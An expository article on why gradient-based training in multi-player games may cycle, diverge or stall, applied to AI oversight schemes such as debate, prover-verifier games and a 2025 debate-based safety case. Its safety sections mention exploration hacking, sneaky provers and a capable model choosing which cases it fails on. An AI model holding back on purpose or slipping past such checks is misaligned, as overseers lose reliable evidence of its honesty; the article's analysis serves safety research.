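# Non-convergence of gradient-based learning in multi-player games

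## Games between learners, and what an equilibrium is

In machine learning, a game is a training setup in which two or more models learn at the same time and the loss of each depends on what the others do. Each model, or each role that one model takes on, is a player. Gradient descent, the standard method for training a single neural network, can be used in games almost unchanged, with every player adjusting its own weights to lower its own loss, but the guarantee that makes it reliable for one network no longer holds. Players that learn against each other may circle a solution forever, move away from it, or settle at a point that is not a solution. Non-convergence is the general name for these failures.

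The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Other examples are self-play programs for Go and poker, and debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue before a weaker judge. The designers of such systems usually describe their goal as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Training may not reach such a state even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about GANs.

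### One loss and several losses

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. Training with one loss repeats such steps. Because each step lowers the loss, training cannot return to earlier weights, and the loss measures progress. Under broad conditions, training converges to a local minimum.

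*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) covers learning with several losses. Player i controls only its own weights wᵢ, but its loss ℓᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) depends on every player's weights. In simultaneous gradient descent, each player computes the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own weights, treating the other players as fixed, and then all players update at once. Together, these gradients form the gradient field. With a single loss, this field is the slope of a surface, but with several losses there may be no such surface, and a player's step may not lower its loss because the other players move too.

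It follows that no single quantity need fall during training. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, an earlier version of the same work, draw the practical consequence: without a single objective there is no general way to measure progress. In a GAN, for instance, the two losses are a poor guide to the quality of the images. (Some games do have a common function that all the players descend, and the field's matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, shows which ones.)

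### Matching pennies

A simple children's game illustrates almost every definition we need. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins a point if they differ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If the two payoffs always added up to some other fixed number, the game would be constant-sum and would have the same equilibria, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change which choices are best for that player.

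In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not be opposed. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that GANs are often general-sum in practice. The usual recommendation is to train the generator on its own loss, which gives stronger gradients early in training, rather than on the exact negative of the discriminator's loss. With more than two players, being zero-sum is a much weaker restriction because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, any n-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others' losses.

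A policy is the rule by which a player acts. In matching pennies it is just a probability of showing heads, p for the matcher and q for the mismatcher. The matcher's expected payoff works out as

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A best response is a policy that does best against the other players' current policies. If q is above one half, the matcher's best response is to show heads every time, and if q is below one half, it is to show tails every time. At exactly one half, every policy does equally well. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, and here the only one is p = q = ½. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing player would switch. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out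 a property specific to finite two-player zero-sum games. All their equilibria have the same payoff, and a player can take its policy from any of them without harm, whichever equilibrium the other player uses.

Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so the useful notion is usually an approximate one. In an approximate equilibrium no player can gain more than a stated amount, ε (epsilon), by changing alone. Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff, πᵢ for its policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's and bᵢ for a best response to them:

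exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [ uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ].

A player's possible gain from switching to a best response is its best-response payoff minus its present payoff. No player's gain can be negative, so the sum of the gains is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the present payoffs cancel, leaving the sum of the best-response payoffs, which *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses as its distance from equilibrium. In matching pennies this sum is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of choosing heads.

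Suppose both players show heads 60% of the time. The matcher averages 0.04 points a round and could gain another 0.16 by always showing heads. The mismatcher could gain 0.24 by always showing tails, so exploitability is 0.40. Wang and colleagues bound each player's gain separately, which makes this pair a 0.24-equilibrium. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) bounds the sum of the gains, called the Nash gap, which makes it a 0.40-equilibrium. Anyone comparing ε across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

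If the mismatcher returns to one half while the matcher stays at 60%, the average score is zero, as at equilibrium, but exploitability is still 0.2. The score between two players does not measure how either would do against an opponent that had learned to beat it.

### Gradient steps on f(x, y) = xy

With x = 2q − 1 and y = 2p − 1, the matcher's payoff is f(x, y) = xy. The mismatcher chooses x to minimize it, and the matcher chooses y to maximize it. If x and y can be any real numbers, rather than only those between −1 and 1, this is the standard example of gradient descent failing in a game. The Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), because when either variable is zero, changing the other doesn't affect the payoff.

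With step size η, a simultaneous step is

x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium after the step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which exceeds one for every η above zero. The geometry is simple. The step (−ηy, ηx) is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the players' present position, so the players move along the tangent of a circle and always finish slightly outside it.

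With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, which compounds to a 145-fold increase over 1,000 steps. The players complete a lap in about 63 steps and finish it roughly 37% further out than they began. A smaller step slows the drift without reversing it. With η = 0.01, the distance grows about 1.65-fold over 10,000 steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift vanishes and the players orbit the equilibrium for ever at their starting radius, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes. No hidden measure of progress can exist on this orbit, because a quantity that fell throughout a lap would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which are the same point.

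The players in this example drift outward even though the gradients are exact and each player has a single weight. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps also diverge at any positive constant step size when x and y are vectors and the payoff is xᵀBy for a matrix B. Restoring the limits on x and y would stop the outward drift, but the players would keep circling. A developer would learn little from watching the payoff, since it passes through its equilibrium value of zero four times a lap.

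A result can describe a player's last iterate or its average iterate. The last iterate is the policy the player holds at the end of training, which is normally the one developers deploy. The average iterate is the mixture of all the policies the player held during training.

### Policies and weights

In matching pennies the players adjusted their probabilities directly, but training a neural network adjusts its weights, which determine the policy through a complicated function. Much of the confusion about what game theory guarantees for machine learning comes from failing to distinguish these two cases.

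Over mixtures of policies, a two-player zero-sum game is always bilinear, meaning that the payoff is a straight-line function of each player's mixture while the other's stays fixed. If a player uses policy A 30% of the time and policy B the rest, it receives 30% of A's payoff plus 70% of B's. For finite games of this form the theory is as good as one could hope. An equilibrium exists and efficient methods, linear programming among them, find it. (Simultaneous gradient descent is not one of these methods, as xy has just shown.)

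This structure disappears when the payoff is treated as a function of the weights. Suppose the matcher's probability of heads is an S-shaped function of one weight, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The payoff is still linear in p, but it is S-shaped in w, so it is neither convex nor concave in w. Nor does averaging the weights of two networks in general give the mixture of their policies. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) describes many machine-learning games as well behaved in the models but not in the weights. Treating each player as a probability distribution over whole networks would restore the structure, but Gidel and colleagues consider that impractical. So a theorem about mixtures of policies need not hold for the weights that gradient descent updates.

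A game between neural networks may have no equilibrium. If each player in matching pennies is a network that can only answer a definite "heads" or "tails", no setting of the weights is an equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves the same for less artificial games. In its example, the data follow a normal distribution, and a limit on the generator's weights prevents its samples from spreading as widely as the data. Several standard GAN designs then have no Nash equilibrium, and one of them, with a quadratic discriminator, does not even have a local one. An equilibrium does exist when the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the paper gives an example where one exists even though the generator cannot. Gidel and colleagues also show that for a class of these games, a single pair of sufficiently large networks can come close to an equilibrium,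 because one large network can imitate a small mixture of smaller ones. Their theorem concerns what the networks can represent, and leaves open whether gradient descent would find this approximate equilibrium.

Since gradients carry only local information, researchers often settle for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can gain by slightly changing its own weights. This can be a very weak condition. Suppose the matcher's probability of heads, p, has a local maximum of 0.3 as a function of its weights, and the mismatcher's, q, has a local maximum of 0.7. With both players at these maxima, the matcher would do better with a higher p and the mismatcher with a higher q, but any small change to a player's weights lowers its probability of heads. Both gradients are zero, and the point is a local Nash equilibrium. Its exploitability is 0.8, out of a maximum of 2 in this game.

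A point where every player's gradient is zero may not even be a local Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues give an example with losses ℓ₁ = x³ + xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, where the first player controls x and the second controls y. Both players' gradients are zero at the origin, but the first player can lower its loss by moving x slightly below zero while y stays fixed.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution when one player commits first, knowing that the other will respond as well as it can. In matching pennies over probabilities, it coincides with the Nash equilibrium, since the only safe commitment is one half. The two can differ in games that are not convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser. Take f(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy − (3/2)y², with x minimising and committing first. The best reply to x is y = 2x/3, which leaves a payoff of x²/6, so the best commitment is x = 0 and the reply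 is y = 0. This point is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y held at zero the payoff is −½x², and the minimiser can lower it by moving x in either direction. Simultaneous gradient descent still converges to this point. From x = y = 1, each step multiplies both numbers by 1 − η, where η is the step size, so both shrink towards zero when η is small.

Whether this counts as success depends on which solution the designer needed. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) argues that the goal in most applications is to minimise the worst case over y, which favours the Stackelberg view. Gidel and colleagues accept that view in some settings, such as training against adversarial attacks, but hold that for many machine-learning problems a valid solution should not depend on who moves first.

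### Four ways for training to end

Training in a game can settle at an equilibrium, cycle, diverge, or stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. All four can occur in games closely related to matching pennies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies zero-sum games that are bilinear in the players' policies, but where each player controls its policy only through a smooth non-linear function. This function serves as a simple model of a neural network.

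If each player has two actions, the equilibrium is mixed and the steps are infinitely small, the players cycle, provided they start where the equilibrium is within reach. With more actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, they may return arbitrarily close to an earlier position without ever repeating it, which also counts as cycling. With finite steps and S-shaped functions like the one above, an energy-like quantity that is lowest at the equilibrium never decreases, so players that start elsewhere cannot settle there. In xy, finite steps make the players diverge. For some choices of function, a whole region of starting points leads to points where both players stop even though their policies are not an equilibrium, much as with the two humps.

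Gradient descent can also settle at an equilibrium if the game has more curvature. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) proves that plain gradient descent typically reaches the equilibrium when the underlying game is strictly convex for one player and strictly concave for the other. The game xy does not meet this condition, but adding a penalty of 0.05x² for the minimiser and 0.05y² for the maximiser makes it do so. With η still at 0.1, 1,000 steps then shrink the distance to the equilibrium about 145-fold instead of enlarging it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend guarantees of this kind to actual networks, but only when the networks are very wide and have two layers, the players take turns to step, and the losses have the required curvature in the networks' outputs.

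Stopping in the wrong place is the easiest of the three failures to mistake for success, because the losses flatten and the weights stop changing. A trained system can also look finished when it is not at an equilibrium. When Farnia and Ozdaglar trained standard GANs to the end, then froze the discriminator and kept training only the generator, the generator's loss immediately began to fall.

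## Write down which equilibrium the safety argument needs

A GAN that stops short of equilibrium may still be useful, because people can look at its images and judge them. Several proposals for overseeing capable AI, however, are meant for tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. The reason for trusting the trained model is that honesty is the equilibrium of the game it trained on.

Such an argument has two parts. A proof about the game can show that the equilibrium policy is honest. Concluding that the trained model is honest also requires showing that training reached that equilibrium, which takes a different kind of evidence. Anyone who relies on one of these schemes should find the sentence where the argument moves from the game to the trained model, and write down which equilibrium that step requires: Nash or Stackelberg, local or global, and for which players.

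### Debate and optimal play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known of these games. Two models receive a question and each states an answer. They choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each model maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without running the debate.

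Suppose two debaters are arguing before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which the judge prefers. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to recognise which reply settles the matter, without having thought of passports beforehand. A debater whose answer has a flaw loses to an opponent who can expose it, so the best opening move is an answer without flaws.

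For the formal version, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. The first debater can force a win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has an answer x₂, and so on until H accepts:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

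If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time. Counting the primes among all 64-bit numbers is an example. The first debater states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the claim about one half must be false too, and the opponent names that half. After 64 halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test.

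The theorem assumes debaters that never miss a winning reply. Even an opponent that names the right half 99% of the time would miss nearly half of all false totals, because it must be right 64 times in a row and 0.99⁶⁴ is about 0.53. Irving and colleagues recognise that only approximately optimal play is achievable. They hope that debaters near the equilibrium would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

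### The step from equilibrium to training

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also rely on a hope to get from optimal play to a trained model. They hope that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find approximate Nash equilibria and that training is stable around them. In a later section on stability, they write that they know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play. Their main evidence for optimism is the success of self-play in games such as Go.

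Their experiment did not test convergence. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed its pixels one at a time to a judge network, with one debater arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in debate. But a tree search with full access to the judge, rather than trained networks, chose the debaters' moves. The result is therefore evidence about what strong play achieves, but it doesn't show whether training would produce such play.

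Irving and colleagues also describe how training might fail. While learning to be honest, both debaters also learn to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, so one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A model with two numbers reproduces this cycle. Let h be the probability that one debater lies, and s the probability that the other refutes a lie. Suppose that an honest debate is a coin toss and that a lie wins unless the opponent refutes it. The first debater then wins with probability

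(1 − h)·½ + h(1 − s) = ½ + h(½ − s).

Apart from a constant and a sign, this is the game xy again, with x = h and y = s − ½. Lying is rewarded when s is below one half. The Nash equilibria form a line, h = 0 with s at least one half, and all of them are honest. But the second debater's gradient on s equals h, which is zero everywhere on that line. Skill at refuting lies brings no reward when nobody lies, so the reward doesn't preserve it.

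Suppose that forgetting subtracts a small constant δ from that gradient. The only resting point moves to h = δ and s = ½, where the debater lies at rate δ and half its lies succeed. With very small steps, the players circle this point instead of settling there. Real debaters can change in many more ways, and practising other skills may preserve their ability to refute lies. Still, the example shows that a run can reach an honest equilibrium and later leave it, so it matters when the developer stops training.

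Irving and colleagues note that training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training sometimes prevents bad cycles but isn't guaranteed to. They also note that a pool isn't always necessary, since the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one and later versions did not.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, but can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. In one protocol, the first debater writes out a computation of T steps, the second names a step it believes is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows roughly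 as T log T, while the number of questions for human judges stays constant.

The theorems establish that for each true answer there is an efficient honest strategy that wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Because the game is zero-sum, this gives a bound for approximate equilibria. If exploitability is ε, the side with the truth must already win with an average probability of at least c − ε, since otherwise it could gain more than ε by switching to the honest strategy. In the version that allows for randomness in human judgement, c is 3/5, so an ε of 0.1 leaves a guaranteed win probability of only 1/2. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict raises c, so the same guarantee holds at a larger ε.

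This bound holds only if the networks can represent the honest strategy and the equilibrium is global. Switching to the honest strategy may require a large change in the weights, and a local Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from small changes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not analyse whether training finds the honest strategy. They describe the models as training through self-play to win the game, and their open problems concern the power of the debaters and the fallibility of the judge. Their scheme also relies on both models after training. The debate still runs, but without human judges, and the user trusts the first model's output as long as the second raises no objection. If the second model can no longer find mistakes, the lack of an objection is no evidence that the output is correct.

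### Games in which the verifier must commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the judge learns too. The judge is a trusted verifier, and it faces a more powerful, untrusted prover. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to make it answer yes regardless of the correct answer. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

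The order of commitment matters a great deal. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders in which the players might choose their policies and learn the question. If the verifier chooses after seeing the question, it can adopt a policy of always giving that question's answer, and it never learns to check a proof. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information.

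When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before the question appears, every sound and complete pair is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs. For example, the prover may send messages that carry no information while the verifier ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the verifier has nothing to learn from the messages and the prover can't influence a verifier that ignores them. So even a proof that training had reached a Nash equilibrium would not show that the pair is sound and complete.

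In the orders of play that work, the verifier commits to a rule first, before the question appears, so the solution is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. If the verifier adopts a sound and complete rule, the prover will respond with valid proofs. The verifier could therefore gain by switching from any worse rule to this one, so no worse rule can be an equilibrium.

Ordinary training does not aim at this solution. Write v and p for the weights of the verifier and the prover, and p*(v) for the prover's best response. A verifier that leads should follow the full derivative of its loss,

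dℓᵥ/dv = ∂ℓᵥ/∂v + (∂ℓᵥ/∂p)(dp*/dv),

where the last term accounts for how the prover will respond. Simultaneous gradient descent keeps only ∂ℓᵥ/∂v. The missing term is often expensive to compute, so Anil and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium instead. They then check whether it is also the Stackelberg equilibrium they need by freezing the verifier and continuing to optimise the prover against it.

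They do prove that gradient descent finds the desired protocol, but only for a toy problem. The input is a single bit, and the rules prevent the prover from sending the message "1" when the bit is 0, so a "1" is always honest. For anything larger, they warn that deploying a system before ensuring that it has reached equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They train a prover to write convincing solutions to school mathematics problems, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. They prove that completeness and soundness correspond to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, assuming the prover can implement any mapping from problems to solutions.

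They then add that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks. Their training aims for an "approximate local equilibrium" among networks, whereas the theorem concerns a global equilibrium among unrestricted provers. The paper contains no result that connects the two.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) find in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the correspondence Anil and colleagues proved between verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria and valid proof systems relies on restrictions on the players' strategies. For example, the prover's message may have to be a fixed function of the question. Without such restrictions, an equilibrium can be an invalid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the correspondence with a game in which the prover and verifier exchange several messages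 and the losses depend on the worst question, not the average one.

That makes the target harder to reach. If a verifier is always fooled on one question in a million, its average loss is almost perfect but its worst-case loss is as high as possible, and the failure would hardly affect ordinary training. The gradient method that Hammond and Adam-Day discuss for Stackelberg equilibria converges only locally and needs second derivatives that are intractable to compute for a large prover. They acknowledge that their experiments use simpler training.

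A more recent design relies less on the game. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for correctness alone, with no opponent. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the frozen solver's answer into a form a verifier can check. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

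The solver's accuracy no longer depends on whether the game converges, but the verifier's soundness still does. Kim and Lee approximate the equilibrium by training the translators and the verifier in alternating rounds. They report two rounds and do not prove that further rounds would converge.

### The 2025 safety case sketch

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The four authors, Irving among them, work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Their outline is especially useful here because it states the convergence assumption as a separate claim and marks where evidence is missing. It has four main claims:

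1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in its setting.

"Global" means that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy, however large the change. Buhl and colleagues specify that the equilibrium is over policies, which determine how a model acts in every debate, not over the moves in a single debate. The error bound in claim 2 applies only if claim 1 is true. They support claim 1 with three subclaims.

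**An equilibrium exists that realistic models could play.** The evidence for this would be a mathematical proof. The sketch's intended protocol is prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns them probabilities. The sketch requires that the second model need at most polynomially more computation than the first. Like the theorems on doubly-efficient debate, such a proof would establish that suitable policies exist.

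**Training has converged to a local equilibrium.** As evidence, Buhl and colleagues propose that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Both are weak evidence. Returns can flatten at a point that is not an equilibrium, as in the games with spurious stopping points described earlier. Win rates are even less informative, because a model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time at every stage of training, whether it is improving, cycling or standing still. Reasonable-looking outputs are weak evidence because debate is meant to supervise answers that people cannot reliably assess by looking at them.

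The hardest of the three claims to establish is **that a local equilibrium is approximately global**. Buhl and colleagues divide it further. They first need to show that training could find a global equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence is that an algorithm can compute equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in linear time. A tabular game is one small enough to write out as a table with a payoff for every combination of choices. They call this evidence weak and point out that debate is not tabular. Gradient descent can also fail on a game that another algorithm solves easily, as it does with matching pennies, so a fast algorithm for tabular games is little evidence about the algorithm developers use.

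They next need to show that training would find the global equilibrium and not some other resting point. They claim that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. They describe this as "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box in their diagram blank. One of the objections they list is that gradient descent may reach a bad local minimum and never reach the equilibrium. They say they have no good evidence against this, though they suggest learning theory might supply some.

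They would then still have to rule out exploration hacking, which they do not yet know how to do robustly. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. The test would also detect failures that are not strategic, because any gain the retrained debater makes is one that training had missed. But it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better response may exist that the retraining did not find.

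Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking matters more than other failures. The small games described so far give some reason to doubt this, because their players cycle, diverge or stop in the wrong place despite having only one or two weights each and no capacity for scheming. The guess may still be right for large language models, which start debate training with broad abilities, but that would need separate evidence.

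The convergence problem recurs in Claim 3. Continued training is supposed to correct the agent when its tasks change, but it also keeps the debaters training against each other. If they were cycling before deployment, they could continue afterwards, and the limit ε would have to hold for every policy they pass through.

Overall, Buhl and colleagues judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their questions for experiments include whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, and they hope for theoretical results that link debate protocols to realistic training methods.

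In the research agenda released alongside the sketch, UK AISI's alignment team asks theorists for guarantees about what training achieves when given enough resources. The team says such guarantees need "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria". It adds that existing learning theory can show convergence to a near-optimum only when everything is convex, and neural network losses are not. (The results on hidden convexity in the previous section go a little further, but they still require losses that are convex in the networks' outputs.) The team is more hopeful about singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's loss shapes what it learns. In August 2025, UK AISI followed up with lists of research areas in learning theory and in guarantees for reinforcement learning.

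Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a small fraction of cases and treats the failures as randomly distributed. According to the agenda, even with a successful proof of this kind, a sufficiently capable model might choose which cases it fails on.

The table sets out what each argument requires. For the two debate papers, the entry "global" follows from the arguments about optimal play above.

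| Scheme | Equilibrium concept | Local or global | Which policy must have it | What fails if training does not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Irving and colleagues | Approximate Nash | Global | Both debaters during training; the answering model in use | Lies that the opponent cannot refute win, and training rewards them |
| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Approximate Nash, with an honest strategy that wins against any opponent | Global | Both debaters, in training and in use | The second model misses errors, and users take its silence as approval |
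| Prover-verifier game, Anil and colleagues | Verifier-leading Stackelberg | Global | The verifier, against a best-responding prover | The verifier ignores proofs or accepts false ones |
| Prover-verifier game for language models, Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier-leading Stackelberg | Global in the theorem; approximately local in training | The verifier and the helpful prover | A better sneaky prover can get wrong solutions accepted |
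| Neural interactive proofs, Hammond and Adam-Day | Approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg on worst-case losses | Global in the theorem; local for the gradient method | The verifier, against every prover | The verifier fails on some questions despite a good average |
| Decoupled game, Kim and Lee | Verifier-leading Stackelberg | Global | The verifier and both translators | Translations may change the answer or mislead the verifier; the solver itself is unaffected |
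| Safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues | Approximate equilibrium over policies | Global | Both debaters at the end of training and throughout deployment | The error bound ε′ no longer applies, and the case for safe deployment loses its basis |

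## Work out from the gradients whether the players will settle

The 2025 safety case sketch offers only weak evidence that training has converged to a local equilibrium. For a game with known losses, a stronger test is to examine the gradients around a resting point, where every player's gradient is zero. If the players are displaced slightly from that point, these gradients determine whether the next updates bring them back or move them further away.

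### The Jacobian and its two parts

The list w holds all the players' weights, and ξ(w) is the gradient field, so simultaneous gradient descent is w ← w − ηξ(w). The Jacobian J is the matrix of the field's derivatives. Its diagonal blocks hold each player's own curvature, the second derivatives of its loss with respect to its own weights. The other blocks hold the effect of one player's weights on another player's gradient. At a small displacement δ from a resting point, the field is approximately Jδ.

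Balduzzi and colleagues split this matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

J = S + A,  S = ½(J + Jᵀ),  A = ½(J − Jᵀ).

With very small steps the displacement follows dδ/dt = −Jδ, and its squared length changes at the rate

d|δ|²/dt = −2δᵀJδ = −2δᵀSδ,

because δᵀAδ is zero for every δ. At each instant, then, S alone sets how fast the players approach the point or leave it, and A only turns them around it. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) puts it the same way. Turning can still affect the outcome. If S pulls in some directions and pushes in others, the rotation may carry the players from one kind of direction to the other.

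As an example, take the penalised version of xy from the first section, f = 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², with x minimising and y maximising. The field is (0.1x + y, −x + 0.1y). With semicolons between rows,

J = [0.1, 1; −1, 0.1],  S = [0.1, 0; 0, 0.1],  A = [0, 1; −1, 0].

The pull is 0.1 in every direction and the rotation has speed 1.

The two pure cases are potential games, where A is zero everywhere, and Hamiltonian games, where S is zero everywhere. In a potential game, the field is the gradient of a single function φ, so simultaneous gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on φ, even if no player knows φ. Balduzzi and colleagues took the name "Hamiltonian" from classical mechanics because, with infinitely small steps, ½|ξ|² stays constant in these games, as energy does in a closed physical system. For xy, this quantity is ½(x² + y²), so the players stay on a circle.

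One has to look at the derivatives to find out whether players will rotate, because a zero-sum game need not be Hamiltonian. Balduzzi and colleagues give the losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), which sum to zero but form a potential game, since neither player's gradient depends on the other's weight. They also give the losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y, with a and b constant, which form a Hamiltonian game that is not zero-sum.

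### From eigenvalues to a step size

An eigenvalue of J is a number λ such that J multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, μ ± iω, and each pair has a plane in which J rotates vectors as well as stretching them. With very small steps, a displacement in that plane scales as e^(−μt) while rotating at speed ω. The players therefore return to the resting point after a small displacement if every eigenvalue has a positive real part. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, players starting at almost any nearby point move away. If the smallest real part is exactly zero, the linear approximation doesn't determine whether the players return.

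With finite steps the displacement follows δ ← (I − ηJ)δ, where I is the identity matrix. A step multiplies the part belonging to μ ± iω by a factor whose square is

(1 − ημ)² + η²ω² = 1 − 2ημ + η²(μ² + ω²).

The middle term is the benefit of the pull, which grows in proportion to η. The last term is the overshoot, which grows with η². The factor is below one exactly when

η < 2μ / (μ² + ω²).

The condition must hold for every eigenvalue. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) proves it with the opposite signs, because the players there maximise. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies the test to a modern design.

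For the penalised game, μ = 0.1 and ω = 1, so the limit on η is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. The first section's η = 0.1 is below this limit. With η = 0.25, the distance would grow about 680-fold in 1,000 steps. Without the rotation, the limit would be 2/μ = 20, so the rotation makes the largest usable step about a hundred times smaller.

This happens because each step in this game points 84 degrees away from the direction of the equilibrium. A short step at that angle brings the players slightly closer to the equilibrium, but a long enough step goes past the closest point and leaves them further away than they started. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that the worse the step is aligned with the right direction, the smaller the learning rate has to be.

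Even the best step size, which is half the limit, or about 0.099 here, reduces the distance by only 0.5% per step, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 1,390 steps. If the pull were ten times weaker, with μ = 0.01, the same reduction would take about 138,000 steps. In a large game, all directions normally share one learning rate, so strong rotation in a single plane slows learning in all the others.

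The formula assumes plain simultaneous gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps running averages of each gradient and its square. These averages become part of the state, so the update has a larger Jacobian. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses this Jacobian. A learning rate that passes the test for plain gradient descent may fail with Adam, and vice versa.

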